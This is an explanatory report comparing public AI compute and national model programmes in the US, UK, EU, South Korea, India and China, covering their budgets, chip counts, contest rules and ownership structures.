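In January 2023 a federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). A year later the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's academic research, started a far smaller pilot with ten other agencies and 25 companies and non-profits.

The pilot gives researchers time on existing supercomputers at universities and national laboratories, along with credits and software from its private partners, but has no large computer of its own. Nvidia pledged $30 million and Microsoft $20 million. Researchers and teachers at American institutions can apply with a proposal, as can small firms that already have a federal grant. By mid-2025, more than 400 research teams had received resources, and the foundation was looking for an organisation to run the programme permanently. It offered up to $35 million,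 enough to pay for coordination but not for a large computer.

If all $50 million from Nvidia and Microsoft bought accelerator time at $3 an hour, it would run about 1,900 accelerators for a year. At the same price, the task force's full budget would have run about 16,500 in each of the six years. The donors can also stop giving, and they gain researchers who know how to use their products. The Genesis Mission's consortium has a similar arrangement, with pledges 48 times as large as the two companies' $50 million.

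### Britain's two university machines

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) uses state-funded machines. The largest, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, cost £225 million and opened fully in July 2025. It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each roughly equal to an H100 for AI work. A smaller machine at Cambridge, Dawn, has about 1,000 Intel accelerators. The universities run the computers, while the science ministry and the public research funder, UKRI, decide who may use them. The government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, has priority access.

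Short projects have been able to get up to 10,000 accelerator-hours. Running continuously, Isambard-AI provides about 48 million accelerator-hours a year, enough for nearly 4,800 such projects. A training run that used the whole machine for three months would displace about 1,200 of them. Officials therefore have to choose between many small users and one serious attempt at a large model, and so far they have mostly served the small users.

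The programme also depends on the government of the day. In August 2024 a new government dropped £500 million of planned spending on AIRR, saying its predecessor had never set the money aside. Five months later it promised to expand the programme's capacity at least twentyfold by 2030. Twenty times the capacity of Isambard-AI would be about 110,000 H100-equivalents.

### The EU's AI factories

In the EU, an "AI factory" is a public supercomputer with staff who help companies and researchers use it for AI. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which buys supercomputers with money from the EU and its member states, oversees 19 AI factories. It also has 13 "antennas", which connect users elsewhere to a factory. According to EuroHPC JU (2026), small firms and start-ups get free, customised support. The EU and its member states planned to invest about €10 billion in supercomputers and AI factories between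 2021 and 2027.

The European Union's most powerful public supercomputer is JUPITER in Jülich, Germany, which cost about €500 million and has the computing power of about 24,000 H100s. A second machine of its class, Alice Recoque, is due in 2027. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) places JUPITER among the world's ten most powerful systems. But those rankings cover scientific supercomputers tested on a standard benchmark and leave out most of the commercial data centres that train frontier models.

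Companies can apply for up to 50,000 accelerator-hours through a fast procedure and for more through a slower one. A start-up can therefore get real help without giving up shares, but it can't plan a business around computing time it has to keep applying for.

### Seven gigafactories

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke in November 2026 of seven AI gigafactories for about €30 billion. Their legal basis is a January 2026 amendment to EuroHPC's founding regulation. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the amendment let the EU either pay part of the cost of the computers or promise to buy computing time. The EU chose the second option. Eighteen member states had signed the agreement to buy computing time jointly when the call opened in July, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website.

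The table shows the minimum sizes and maximum EU payments for each project in EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026).

| | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | 4 | 3 |
| H100-equivalents at first | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| H100-equivalents at full size | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU payment for the first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU payment in total | €500 million | €1 billion |

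Member states must at least match the EU's money, which brings the public total to about €10 billion, a third of the €30 billion headline figure. Only the first phase is firm, with €1 billion from the EU and at least as much from the states, or about 7 percent of the headline figure. The rest depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

The EU will pay at most 17 percent of what a group spends on computing equipment. Payments begin only once the machines are running, so the private partners must raise the money first. EuroHPC JU expects each gigafactory to cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion, so a start-up could hardly lead a bid, though it could join one.

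Public buyers will probably get only a small part of each machine. At an assumed price of €2 per H100-equivalent hour, the first €400 million of EU and national money for a large project would buy 200 million hours over five years. That equals full-time use of about 4,600 of 40,000 chips, or 11 percent, and the share would be smaller if the price included expensive support services. The operator can sell the rest. If a public user needs one large block of chips to train a big model, the operator only has to make its best efforts to provide it.

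Bids for the large projects closed on December 3, 2026. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved the deadline for medium projects to February 4, 2027, because some member states needed more time to commit money. Before the delay, Agence Europe reported that EuroHPC expected to choose the winners in early 2027 and that the sites should open within 18 months of signing, so most will probably not open before 2028.

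### Bidders and their customers

In 2025, 76 groups told the European Commission that they might build an AI gigafactory. Nokia, the telecoms company Telia, the AI cloud companies Nscale and Verda, and the energy-storage company Skeleton are bidding together and plan linked sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden (Stan, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, 2026). Portugal's state development bank is steering a bid for the port of Sines, with up to €200 million of national money for computing time (The Portugal Brief, *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid*, 2026).

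Rhein-Zeitung's *EU startet Milliardenprojekt für sieben KI-Gigafactories* (2026) names Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Digits, part of the retail group behind Lidl, among the contenders for the EU's seven AI gigafactories. Both are large incumbents in their own industries but would be fairly new to owning AI compute on this scale. If they win, they will slightly reduce the share of AI compute held by the five American companies that own most of it.

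The gigafactories' owners may still rent much of that compute to the same American companies. Bidders have to show that they can find customers, for example with letters of intent or signed contracts, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the few that can promise to rent tens of thousands of chips for years. EuroHPC JU allows "hyperscalers", the largest cloud companies, to be main customers. The services they run on their part of a gigafactory may be exempt from the rules that keep the rest of it under European control. Open Future therefore sees a risk that a programme meant to reduce dependence on these companies will need their money to cover its costs.

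Epoch AI lists Microsoft as the user of Nscale's chips at a private data centre in Sines, Portugal. It projects that the site will have about 470,000 H100-equivalents by September 2027, nearly five times the minimum for a large gigafactory.

In March 2026, KI Bundesverband (2026), a German association of AI companies, asked EuroHPC to reject any bid in which a large non-European cloud company held a dominant position. EuroHPC partly met this request. Each bidding group's lead partner must be under EU control, so an American cloud company can take part but cannot lead. A public board must approve major changes of ownership and can block foreign users on security grounds, even in the part of the site that a large cloud company rents. Bidders that start with a few big customers must also show how they will add more European customers.

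These rules make it hard for an American company to take over a gigafactory, but they do less to limit the influence of a customer that rents half the capacity and could threaten to leave. Without such customers, though, some of the sites might never get financing, and European developers would get no new compute from them. A limit on how much any one customer may rent would address the problem more directly than a promise to diversify later.

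### Comparison with Colossus 2

Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, was the largest AI data centre by power in September 2026. Epoch AI estimated its IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware, at 946 megawatts. By November, a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic had passed it with 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

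Chips are a better measure than megawatts because newer chips do more work with the same power. Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would have about 1.1 million H100-equivalents from July 2026. The last column of the table below shows how long each system would take to complete a training run the size of GPT-5's if it did nothing else. *Power & grid demand*, a website that reposts Epoch AI's data, puts that run at about 6.3 × 10²⁵ operations. The calculation assumes that an H100 runs at 40 percent of its peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second.

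| System | H100-equivalents | Share of Colossus 2 | Time for a GPT-5-sized run |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR's $50 million in pledges, spent in one year | 1,900 | 0.2% | 2.6 years |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 0.5% | 11 months |
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 2.2% | 11 weeks |
| One large gigafactory at full size | 100,000 | 9% | 18 days |
| Colossus 2 | 1,100,000 | 100% | 40 hours |

The NAIRR figure leaves out the government's own supercomputers, so it understates the pilot's total capacity. The training times, however, make the public machines look more capable than they are, because OpenAI has replaced GPT-5, released in August 2025, with stronger models, and because a developer needs a great deal of compute for experiments before the final run. Still, JUPITER could train a large model if Europe gave one team the whole machine for a few months. The public's first share of a large gigafactory, about 4,600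 chips, would need 13 months to do the same.

Together, the seven gigafactories would start with at least 220,000 H100-equivalents, a fifth of Colossus 2's total. At full size they would have at least 600,000, or 55 percent of that total. The four medium sites must reach 120 megawatts of power each and the three large ones 150, for a total of 930 megawatts, almost the same as Colossus 2. With the latest chips, that much power could run far more than 600,000 H100-equivalents, but bidders do not have to install more, and they get no EU money above the maximum if they do.

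Private sites will also have grown by the time the gigafactories open. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the most powerful AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and it projects that Meta's Hyperion site will reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. The first phase of all seven gigafactories combined would equal about 6 percent of Hyperion's projected capacity.

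### What an allotment can train

An ordinary user gets much less than a whole machine. Take a British award of 10,000 accelerator-hours:

10,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second = 1.44 × 10²² operations

A common rule is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Another is that training on about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of limited compute. A model with N parameters then needs 6 × N × 20N = 120N² operations, so the award could train a useful research model with about 11 billion parameters on 220 billion tokens. Matching GPT-5's training run would take about 4,400 such awards, and Colossus 2 could do the work of one award in 33 seconds.

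Teams with larger allotments have built more. A group of European universities and companies used the public MareNostrum 5 computer in Barcelona to train EuroLLM-9B, an open-weight model that covers all 24 official EU languages. It has 9 billion parameters and was trained on about 4 trillion tokens, which took roughly 2.2 × 10²³ operations, about 1/290 of GPT-5's total. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, trained a version of its OLMo model on LUMI, a EuroHPC machine in Finland, and published the model with its training data and code.

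The most ambitious example is Apertus, which public institutions in Switzerland, outside the EU, trained on their national supercomputer. It has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the same rule, training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the total for GPT-5. Apertus shows that a public body can train a large model if it gives one team a large enough share of a supercomputer. None of these models has taken much business from the leading developers, but that was not their main purpose. They support languages that commercial developers may neglect, and they let outsiders study how training shaped a model.

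### Whether public compute disperses control

These programmes have given many users compute for work on AI models but have not produced a frontier developer. They make it easier to enter research and to build small or specialised models. Because training methods are improving, the same award of compute will probably produce a better model next year. But the leading developers benefit from many of the same improvements and have far more compute.

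Despite critics' worries, public compute orders are too small to strengthen Nvidia much. Isambard-AI and JUPITER both use its chips, and Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, expects the gigafactories' chips to come from America too. But the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If Nvidia had made 60 percent of them and also supplied all 600,000 for the gigafactories, its share would rise to just over 61 percent.

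The missed opportunity to support new chip designers may be more important than the harm. A public buyer can give a new designer its first large order, as the American military did in the 1960s. Governments sometimes buy from Nvidia's rivals: Dawn uses Intel's accelerators and LUMI uses AMD's. ServerNews' *Европейские ИИ-гигафабрики ÆTHER получат суверенные чипы Axelera и SiPearl* (2026) describes a gigafactory bid that would use chips from two European designers. The EU's scoring works against such a bid because it rewards the latest technology and a low price per unit of computing, and a first product seldom has either. EuroHPC JU encourages bidders to consider European chips in the second phase but does not require any.

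Public ownership also changes who can cut off a user. A British researcher who is refused by a cloud company or can't afford its prices can apply to use Isambard-AI, but officials can refuse too. EU rules can stop a foreign owner from reading the data in a gigafactory, but they can't stop the US government from restricting future chip shipments. Seven separate operators would give European users more places to apply than Britain's two machines do.

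Public compute may be most effective as a check on the leading developers when outside teams use it to test their models. Looking for dangerous behaviour in a model takes much less compute than training it, so an ordinary award can support a lot of testing. A team can download an open-weight model and start, but to test a closed one beyond what paying customers can do, it also needs the developer's permission, however much public computing time it has.

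## National AI models in South Korea and India

The public computing programmes in Europe and the United States mostly let users decide what to build. South Korea and India use public computing to develop national AI models. South Korea chose five teams in 2025 and eliminates some after each round of tests. India sells cheap computing time to hundreds of projects and also backs selected developers.

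### The Korean contest

In June 2025, South Korea announced a contest to develop models that Korean organisations could train, change and run without depending on a foreign developer. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) reports that 15 groups applied and the government chose five. Their leaders were Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI (a unit of a games group) and the start-up Upstage. The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025) put their combined support at 200 billion won, about $150 million.

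For the first round, the government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 H100 GPUs from two of the teams, SK Telecom and Naver, for the other three to use. It spent about $45 million on data, mostly on books, news articles and broadcasts that all five teams could use. It also offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but only Upstage accepted.

The plan was to test the teams every six months and cut them from five to four, then three, then two. Each evaluation is out of 100 points, with 40 for benchmarks, 35 for the opinions of ten outside experts and 25 for user tests.

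A model also has to be independent. The science ministry defined an independent model as a Korean one whose developer carried out every step from design to pre-training, the main stage of training, instead of adapting a foreign model. Teams could use published foreign designs but had to start from untrained parameters. They also needed the right to keep developing and running the model without outside interference, according to Digital Today.

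In January 2026 the ministry eliminated NC AI, which had come last. It also removed Naver Cloud, which had enough points to continue, because its model used an image-reading component already trained by the Chinese company Alibaba. Naver replied that it had its own version and could swap it in at any time. Kan and colleagues write that officials specified the rule on such components only after the teams had submitted their models.

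Kyung-jeon Lee, a professor quoted in Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*, thinks the ministry should care about the right to modify and run a model rather than who trained each part. He has a point, since Alibaba cannot switch off parameters that Naver has already downloaded. But a team that borrows a component does not learn to make one, and may have to wait for Alibaba to release a better version. In July, Naver went beyond borrowing a component and announced that it was basing its models on Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open model from Nvidia.

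### The highest benchmark score

The ministry filled the empty place with Motif Technologies, a start-up with fewer than 30 staff that had failed to get into the contest in 2025. By August its Motif 3 model led the four remaining teams on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of reasoning, coding, knowledge and other skills. It scored 47, ahead of Upstage at 37, SK Telecom at 35 and LG at 31. The ministry ranked Motif 3 as the best model from outside the United States and China, but then eliminated the company from the contest.

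The scoring rules explain how this could happen. The index counted for 25 of the 100 points, and the ministry seems to have divided each index score by four, so Motif's 16-point lead over LG shrank to four points. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, reported that the gap between the best and worst teams was 2.4 points in the expert scores and 5 points in the user scores. A team that came last in both could lose 7.4 points, and according to Kan and colleagues, Motif came last in both. 서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*, reported that Upstage got through without leading on any of the five sub-scores that the ministry published.

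The ministry says it agreed the criteria with the teams in advance and wanted models that people would use, not just ones that did well on tests, which is a reasonable aim for a programme meant to serve Korean industry and public offices. But Kan and colleagues note that testers knew which company had made each model, and that experts scored vague qualities such as "future plans", which probably helped large companies. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif asked for the detailed scores but did not ask to be reinstated. The ministry also asked Artificial Analysis to check a suspicion that developers had tuned their models to the benchmark, and the firm found no evidence of systematic memorisation.

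### How staged elimination works

A government that picks a champion at the start has to judge teams before they have trained the model it wants. In a staged contest, it can give several teams modest support, evaluate their models, and then give more to the better teams.

South Korea has given each of its three remaining teams more chips, mostly by redistributing those of the team it eliminated. If all four teams had 768 Nvidia B200 chips in the first half of 2026, as Motif did, they used 3,072 in total. The remaining three now get about 1,000 each, or about 3,000 in total.

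The threat of losing this support keeps the teams competing. 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*, reports that six months of chips are worth about 40 billion won, or $30 million, per team. A team that raises its chance of surviving by 10 percentage points therefore gains 4 billion won in expected support. This pressure ends with the last cut, because the plan gives both finalists 1,000 chips throughout 2027. The number of winners is fixed in advance, so one of the three remaining teams will be cut even if all three are excellent.

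Each round of cuts also gives officials another chance to drop the best team. If that team has a 90 percent chance of passing each of three evaluations, it has only a 73 percent chance of passing them all. Letting rejected teams back in would correct some of these mistakes, and Motif's route into the contest shows that reconsidering a team can be worthwhile. But when the ministry invited applications in January, Naver Cloud and NC AI declined to try again. So did Kakao, another large internet company, which had failed to get in the first time. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, has since acknowledged that elimination carried a stigma.

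A developer can lose the contest and stay in business. Naver Cloud won a separate state-backed project in September, according to The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026). Motif has raised only $17 million, and Kan and colleagues think it may have to leave Korea to find money and chips.

### From five teams to one company?

LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage were still competing in South Korea's sovereign model project in late 2026. Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, expects the ministry to choose two finalists in February 2027, though officials had earlier aimed for the end of 2026.

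By then the government may have moved on to a larger, separate project to build a frontier model. It plans to invest 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion), ten times the contest's total budget of roughly $350 million. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that 3.9 trillion won would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and the rest for training data. The state would take equity, private companies would have to match its investment, and the participants might form a single new company. The project's funding is in addition to 21.3 trillion won for AI, chips and data centres in the 2027 budget plan, according to Stan (2026), in *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’*.

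Ryu said that companies and experts agreed that Korea could catch up only by concentrating its resources. In 안 (2026), *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*, he said matching the richest American companies was unrealistic and set the best Chinese open models as the target instead. The argument for scale has merit because the cost of a frontier model leaves little room for several teams in one medium-sized country. But the companies he consulted could receive the money, and Motif came close to the leading open-weight models after spending about $15 million on computing, including its experiments.

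If both finalists join the new project, the contest will have ended in a merger. The concentration index is 2,000 for five equally supported teams, 5,000 for two and 10,000 for a single company. Ryu promised start-ups a fair chance to take part, but the project requires matching funds, so a company of Motif's size could probably join only as a junior partner.

### The IndiaAI Mission

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.1 billion) over five years. More than 40 percent of the budget subsidises computing, according to an analysis cited in Sahdev's *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (2026). Private companies bid to supply the chips, and approved start-ups and researchers pay about 65 rupees (roughly $0.70) an hour per chip. The pool has more than 38,000 chips. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely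 to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) counts 14 winning suppliers, with chips from Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Amazon and Google.

By August 2026 India's government had approved 9.3 million chip-hours for 237 projects, as ANI reported in *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The average of about 39,000 hours per project is nearly four times the largest of Britain's short awards. The total is much less than the pool could supply, since its 38,000 chips could provide 9.3 million hours in about ten days of continuous use. Some of the gap may be chips set aside for model developers, but the suppliers probably have spare capacity, since they are now likely to offer it to foreign companies.

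South Korea concentrates its chips far more than India does. A Korean team with 1,000 chips gets 4.4 million chip-hours in six months, so the three remaining teams together get more hours than all 237 Indian projects, and on newer chips. The Korean teams pay nothing, while an Indian developer would pay about $3 million for the same number of hours as one Korean team. That is cheap, but it may still discourage people who have no serious plan for using the hours.

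The mission also backs 20 proposals for Indian foundation models. Twelve are for large models that handle images or sound as well as text, and eight are for small language models. The best-known developer, Sarvam, announced Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B in February 2026. It trained both from scratch in India on the mission's chips and published their parameters under a permissive licence. It had adapted its previous model from one by the French company Mistral.

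The government was set to take 1 to 2 percent of Sarvam in return for the subsidised computing, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. The stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million at the company's valuation of $1.5 billion. A stake that small gives the government hardly any say as a shareholder, and it has more influence through its decisions about who gets subsidised chips.

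In November Sarvam drew criticism for offering its customers Chinese open-weight models. The government answered that it had supported Sarvam's own models, not its commercial services, and Sarvam said it ran those services on privately funded chips (Amar Ujala, *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद*, 2026). Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions,Where is Its AI Industry?*, blame government policy more than the company, arguing that India has picked champions without building the industry around them. Sahdev objects on other grounds, arguing that computing gets cheaper every year without public help, while only the government will collect good data in India's many languages.

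### Distance from the frontier

The table compares the models on the Artificial Analysis index. The American and Korean scores are from August and early September 2026, and Sarvam's is from April.

| Model | Country | Score | Share of top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | United States | 66 | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | United States | 61 | 92% |
| Motif 3 | South Korea | 47 | 71% |
| Solar Open2 (Upstage) | South Korea | 37 | 56% |
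| A.X K2 (SK Telecom) | South Korea | 35 | 53% |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 (LG) | South Korea | 31 | 47% |
| Sarvam 105B | India | 18 | 27% |

The American scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and the Indian score from its *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026). South Korea originally wanted its models to perform about 95 percent as well as the world's leading models, which would have required a score of about 63. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Sarvam, whose models are several months older and meant largely for Indian languages. It also does not show that a contest works better than cheap computing, because several of the Korean companies began training language models before ChatGPT was released.

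The Korean models may also be further behind than the table suggests. In October Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a harder version of the index, with more questions that developers cannot see in advance, and the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one grew from 3 points to 12. The leading models have also improved. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 62 on the new version in November, five points more than GPT-6 Astra but still behind Claude Fable 5.2 (Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026)).

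### Control at home and abroad

Both programmes have added developers just below the frontier, but none at it. South Korea has at least four companies that can train a respectable model from scratch, and India has at least one. If Korean models ever took 5 percent of a world market otherwise split equally between the United States and China, the concentration index by country would fall from 5,000 to about 4,540. That is a modest change, but buyers who distrust both countries would have an alternative.

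Entry is easier in India. A start-up there can apply for a few thousand chip-hours without competing against other applicants, while a Korean newcomer had to win one of a handful of places. But cheap hours mainly help with small models and applications. An Indian developer building a large model also needs to be selected by officials, much as a Korean one does.

The South Korean and Indian governments can both cut off a developer's access to subsidised chips. Korean officials have more power to do this because they review every team twice a year and can decide what counts as independent or useful. India has many chip suppliers, so no single supplier can shut a project out, but they all offer the subsidised rate only to government-approved users.

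Open weights matter for the last of the three questions. All four Korean teams published their models, and so did Sarvam. Anyone who has downloaded Motif 3 can keep running and adapting it, regardless of the ministry's view of Motif or whether the company survives. This applies equally to a hospital, a foreign start-up and a Korean ministry. Kan and colleagues note, however, that a developer can choose not to publish its next model, and that some open licences have become stricter. Users could then be left with an ageing model.

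Publishing a model doesn't mean that people will use it. South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, acknowledged in September that many Korean workplaces still use Chinese open-weight models (서 (2026), *배경훈 부총리 "독파모 계속된다…프론티어 AI에도 도전"*). If a free Korean model is weaker than a free Chinese one, it is mainly useful as a backup.

### Sovereign models on foreign chips

One objection to calling these models sovereign is that they depend on American chips. Korean teams train on Nvidia's chips, and every chip company on Business Standard's list for India is American. More than four-fifths of the money for South Korea's frontier project would go to Nvidia hardware. South Korea has also signed an agreement with AMD, which may get it better prices but does not protect it from the US government, since AMD is also American. Two Korean companies, Rebellions and FuriosaAI, design AI chips, and Upstage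 works with FuriosaAI, but Kan and colleagues judge both chip companies to be well behind Nvidia and AMD.

The objection is strongest for future models. If Washington stopped chip exports to Korea, the chips already in Korean data centres would keep working, as would the models trained on them, but Korean developers would fall behind over the next few years as rivals moved to better hardware. A company that rents an American model over the internet could lose access the same day. This risk is plausible, since Kan and colleagues say the US government has already temporarily banned one Anthropic model and delayed two from OpenAI. A country with its own model would still need to find another supplier, but it would have more time to do so.

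South Korea has some leverage because Nvidia's accelerators need high-bandwidth memory, and SK Hynix and Samsung make most of it. Withholding that memory would be very costly for a country that depends heavily on chip exports, so the threat is credible only in a serious dispute. India has nothing comparable. Its best protection is probably Nvidia's interest in having more customers. A few American cloud companies and AI developers buy a large share of Nvidia's chips, and most of these companies are designing replacements. That gives Nvidia a good reason to sell to India, but it can't if the US government refuses a licence.

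## China's support for chips and AI developers

South Korea and India train their national models on American chips. China has been trying to make its own chips since 2014, and its government has put far more money into chip makers than into AI developers. One company, SMIC, now manufactures most of the AI processors made in China, while about ten Chinese companies train large general-purpose models.

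### The Big Fund

China supports its chip industry largely by buying shares. The China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, has raised money in three phases.

| Phase | Year | Capital | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2014 | 139 billion yuan | Many kinds of chip company, including SMIC |
| II | 2019 | 204 billion yuan | Foundries and chip-making equipment |
| III | 2024 | 344 billion yuan | Parts of the supply chain where China depends most on imports |

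The sums for the first two phases come from Asia Society's *China’s Big Fund 3.0* and eeNews Europe's *China doubles down on Big Fund with US$47.5 billion third phase*. The total for all three phases is 687 billion yuan, or about $95 billion at the 2024 exchange rate, more than twice what the CHIPS Act set aside for factories. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the Big Fund is meant to recover its money and American factories also receive a large tax credit.

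Phase III of the Big Fund has 19 shareholders. The finance ministry holds 17.4 percent, or 60 billion yuan, and an arm of the state-owned China Development Bank holds 10.5 percent, according to TechNode's *China’s Big Fund registers new chip company with $47.5 billion capital* (2024). Six other state banks are putting in a combined 114 billion yuan, a third of the total, according to figures in The Standard.

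The fund began by spreading its money widely, and critics blamed this "scattergun" approach for waste and fraud. Corruption investigators later targeted several of its former executives, according to Caixin Global's *China Piles $47.5 Billion Into Big Fund III to Boost Chip Development* (2024). Fortune (2024) calls the results of the first two phases mixed but names SMIC and Yangtze Memory (YMTC) among the successes. SMIC made the 7-nanometre processor in the phone that Huawei launched in 2023, three years after US rules cut Huawei off from TSMC. China had no maker of flash memory before YMTC.

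The fund has also invested in CXMT, a DRAM maker that got its start with help from the city of Hefei. CXMT is a national champion in China but a newcomer to the world market, which three companies dominate, so its growth would make world DRAM production less concentrated.

Huawei has a network of suppliers, some of them funded by its home city, Shenzhen. For example, a Shenzhen government fund owns SiCarrier, which develops chip-making machines. Huawei designs AI processors but has relied on SMIC to manufacture them, as most other Chinese designers now do. SMIC therefore has much the same position in China as TSMC has elsewhere. The state is among SMIC's largest shareholders, so it could influence whether Huawei or a smaller rival gets wafers when capacity is short.

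SMIC cannot buy EUV scanners, because the Dutch government does not let ASML sell them to China. Chinese engineers have reportedly built a prototype in Shenzhen, but it may not produce working chips before 2028. Until then, China is unlikely to have even one foundry at the world's leading edge, however much the Big Fund spends.

### State credit and Huawei's rise

Huawei had grown large in telephone networks before it turned to AI chips. State banks helped it grow by lending to its customers. The China Development Bank offered those customers $10 billion of credit in 2004 and raised the amount to $30 billion in 2009. The Wall Street Journal estimated in 2019 that Huawei had received up to $75 billion in state support over about 25 years, including $46 billion in loans, credit lines and other help from state lenders. Huawei replied that its research grants were small and not unusual.

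An example with invented numbers shows how much loans to customers can matter. A telephone company wants to buy a $100 million network and pay for it over ten years. If it borrows at 10 percent to buy from a European supplier, it pays $16.3 million a year. If a Chinese state bank lends it the money at 5 percent to buy from Huawei, it pays about $13 million a year. The European supplier would have to cut its price by about 20 percent to match those payments.

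Credit of this kind favours a company that is already winning foreign contracts. But credit alone cannot explain Huawei's success, because its Chinese rival ZTE had similar credit and stayed much smaller. Huawei also spent heavily on research. The success of both companies in 5G was nonetheless one reason Beijing trusted state investment when it turned to AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

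### Vouchers, funds and purchase rules

Support for AI developers comes in smaller amounts and from many more officials. At least 17 cities have promised start-ups computing vouchers worth $140,000 to $280,000 each, according to PYMNTS's *China Offers ‘Computing Vouchers’ to Small AI Startups*. AI News reported that Hangzhou planned to give out 250 million yuan in computing subsidies. Shanghai's subsidies in 2025 were larger, with 600 million yuan for computing, 300 million for using other companies' models and 100 million for training data (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more*, 2025).

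Shanghai's 600 million yuan in computing vouchers cover up to 30 percent of the rent for computing power, so they can support about 2 billion yuan ($280 million) of rentals. At $3 an hour, that would rent about 10,600 accelerators for a year, twice as many as Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer has. The help for any one start-up is modest. At that price, even a $280,000 voucher would pay for about 93,000 accelerator-hours, roughly a five-hundredth of GPT-5's training run.

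Some local money goes to companies that use AI rather than build models. In two Shanghai districts, a start-up can get up to 1 million yuan for each type of voucher, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026). A second scheme offers up to 40 million yuan for renting AI computing, according to the same government's *Shanghai boosts support for AI in manufacturing* (2026). It will mostly suit established manufacturers.

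The central government has a 60-billion-yuan national AI fund, based in Shanghai. The fund is large compared with any city's vouchers, but only as large as the finance ministry's share of the Big Fund's third phase. The government is also linking public and private data centres into a national computing network, with many sites in western provinces that have plentiful renewable energy. Some of these data centres were poorly built, according to the newsletter High Capacity, and the network's capacity remains far below America's.

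Officials also steer demand towards Chinese chips. Jiang reported in the South China Morning Post that the city of Beijing would subsidise companies that bought domestic AI processors. In late 2023 the government barred Intel and AMD processors from official computers, and in 2025 it reportedly told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Huawei gains most from these rules because it is the largest Chinese supplier. Developers that have to use weaker chips train their models more slowly, so the state's chip policy can hold back its AI developers.

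### Who owns the model developers

The companies that train large general-purpose models in China include Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun. Most belong mainly to private owners. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are listed companies, and Alibaba has invested in Moonshot. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.AI, which took money from several cities' investment funds before it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

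DeepSeek shows how quickly the state's share of a developer's funding can change. A hedge fund run by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for its early models. The company first took outside money in June 2026, in a round that raised more than $7 billion. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reported that Liang himself supplied a controlling share. State investors put in only 2 percent. A second round in October raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion), 27 percent of it from the state, according to *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (Eastmoney, 2026), which summarises reporting by The Information. The state supplied 19 percent of the total across both rounds, or roughly 30 billion yuan.

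The national AI fund's votes in DeepSeek matter more than the money it invested. In the first round, outside investors had to put their money into an entity that Liang held, give up their votes and keep their shares for five years unless DeepSeek listed earlier. The national AI fund was the only exception. It invested about 1 billion yuan, a fiftieth of the round, and kept its votes, while Tencent invested ten times as much and got no votes.

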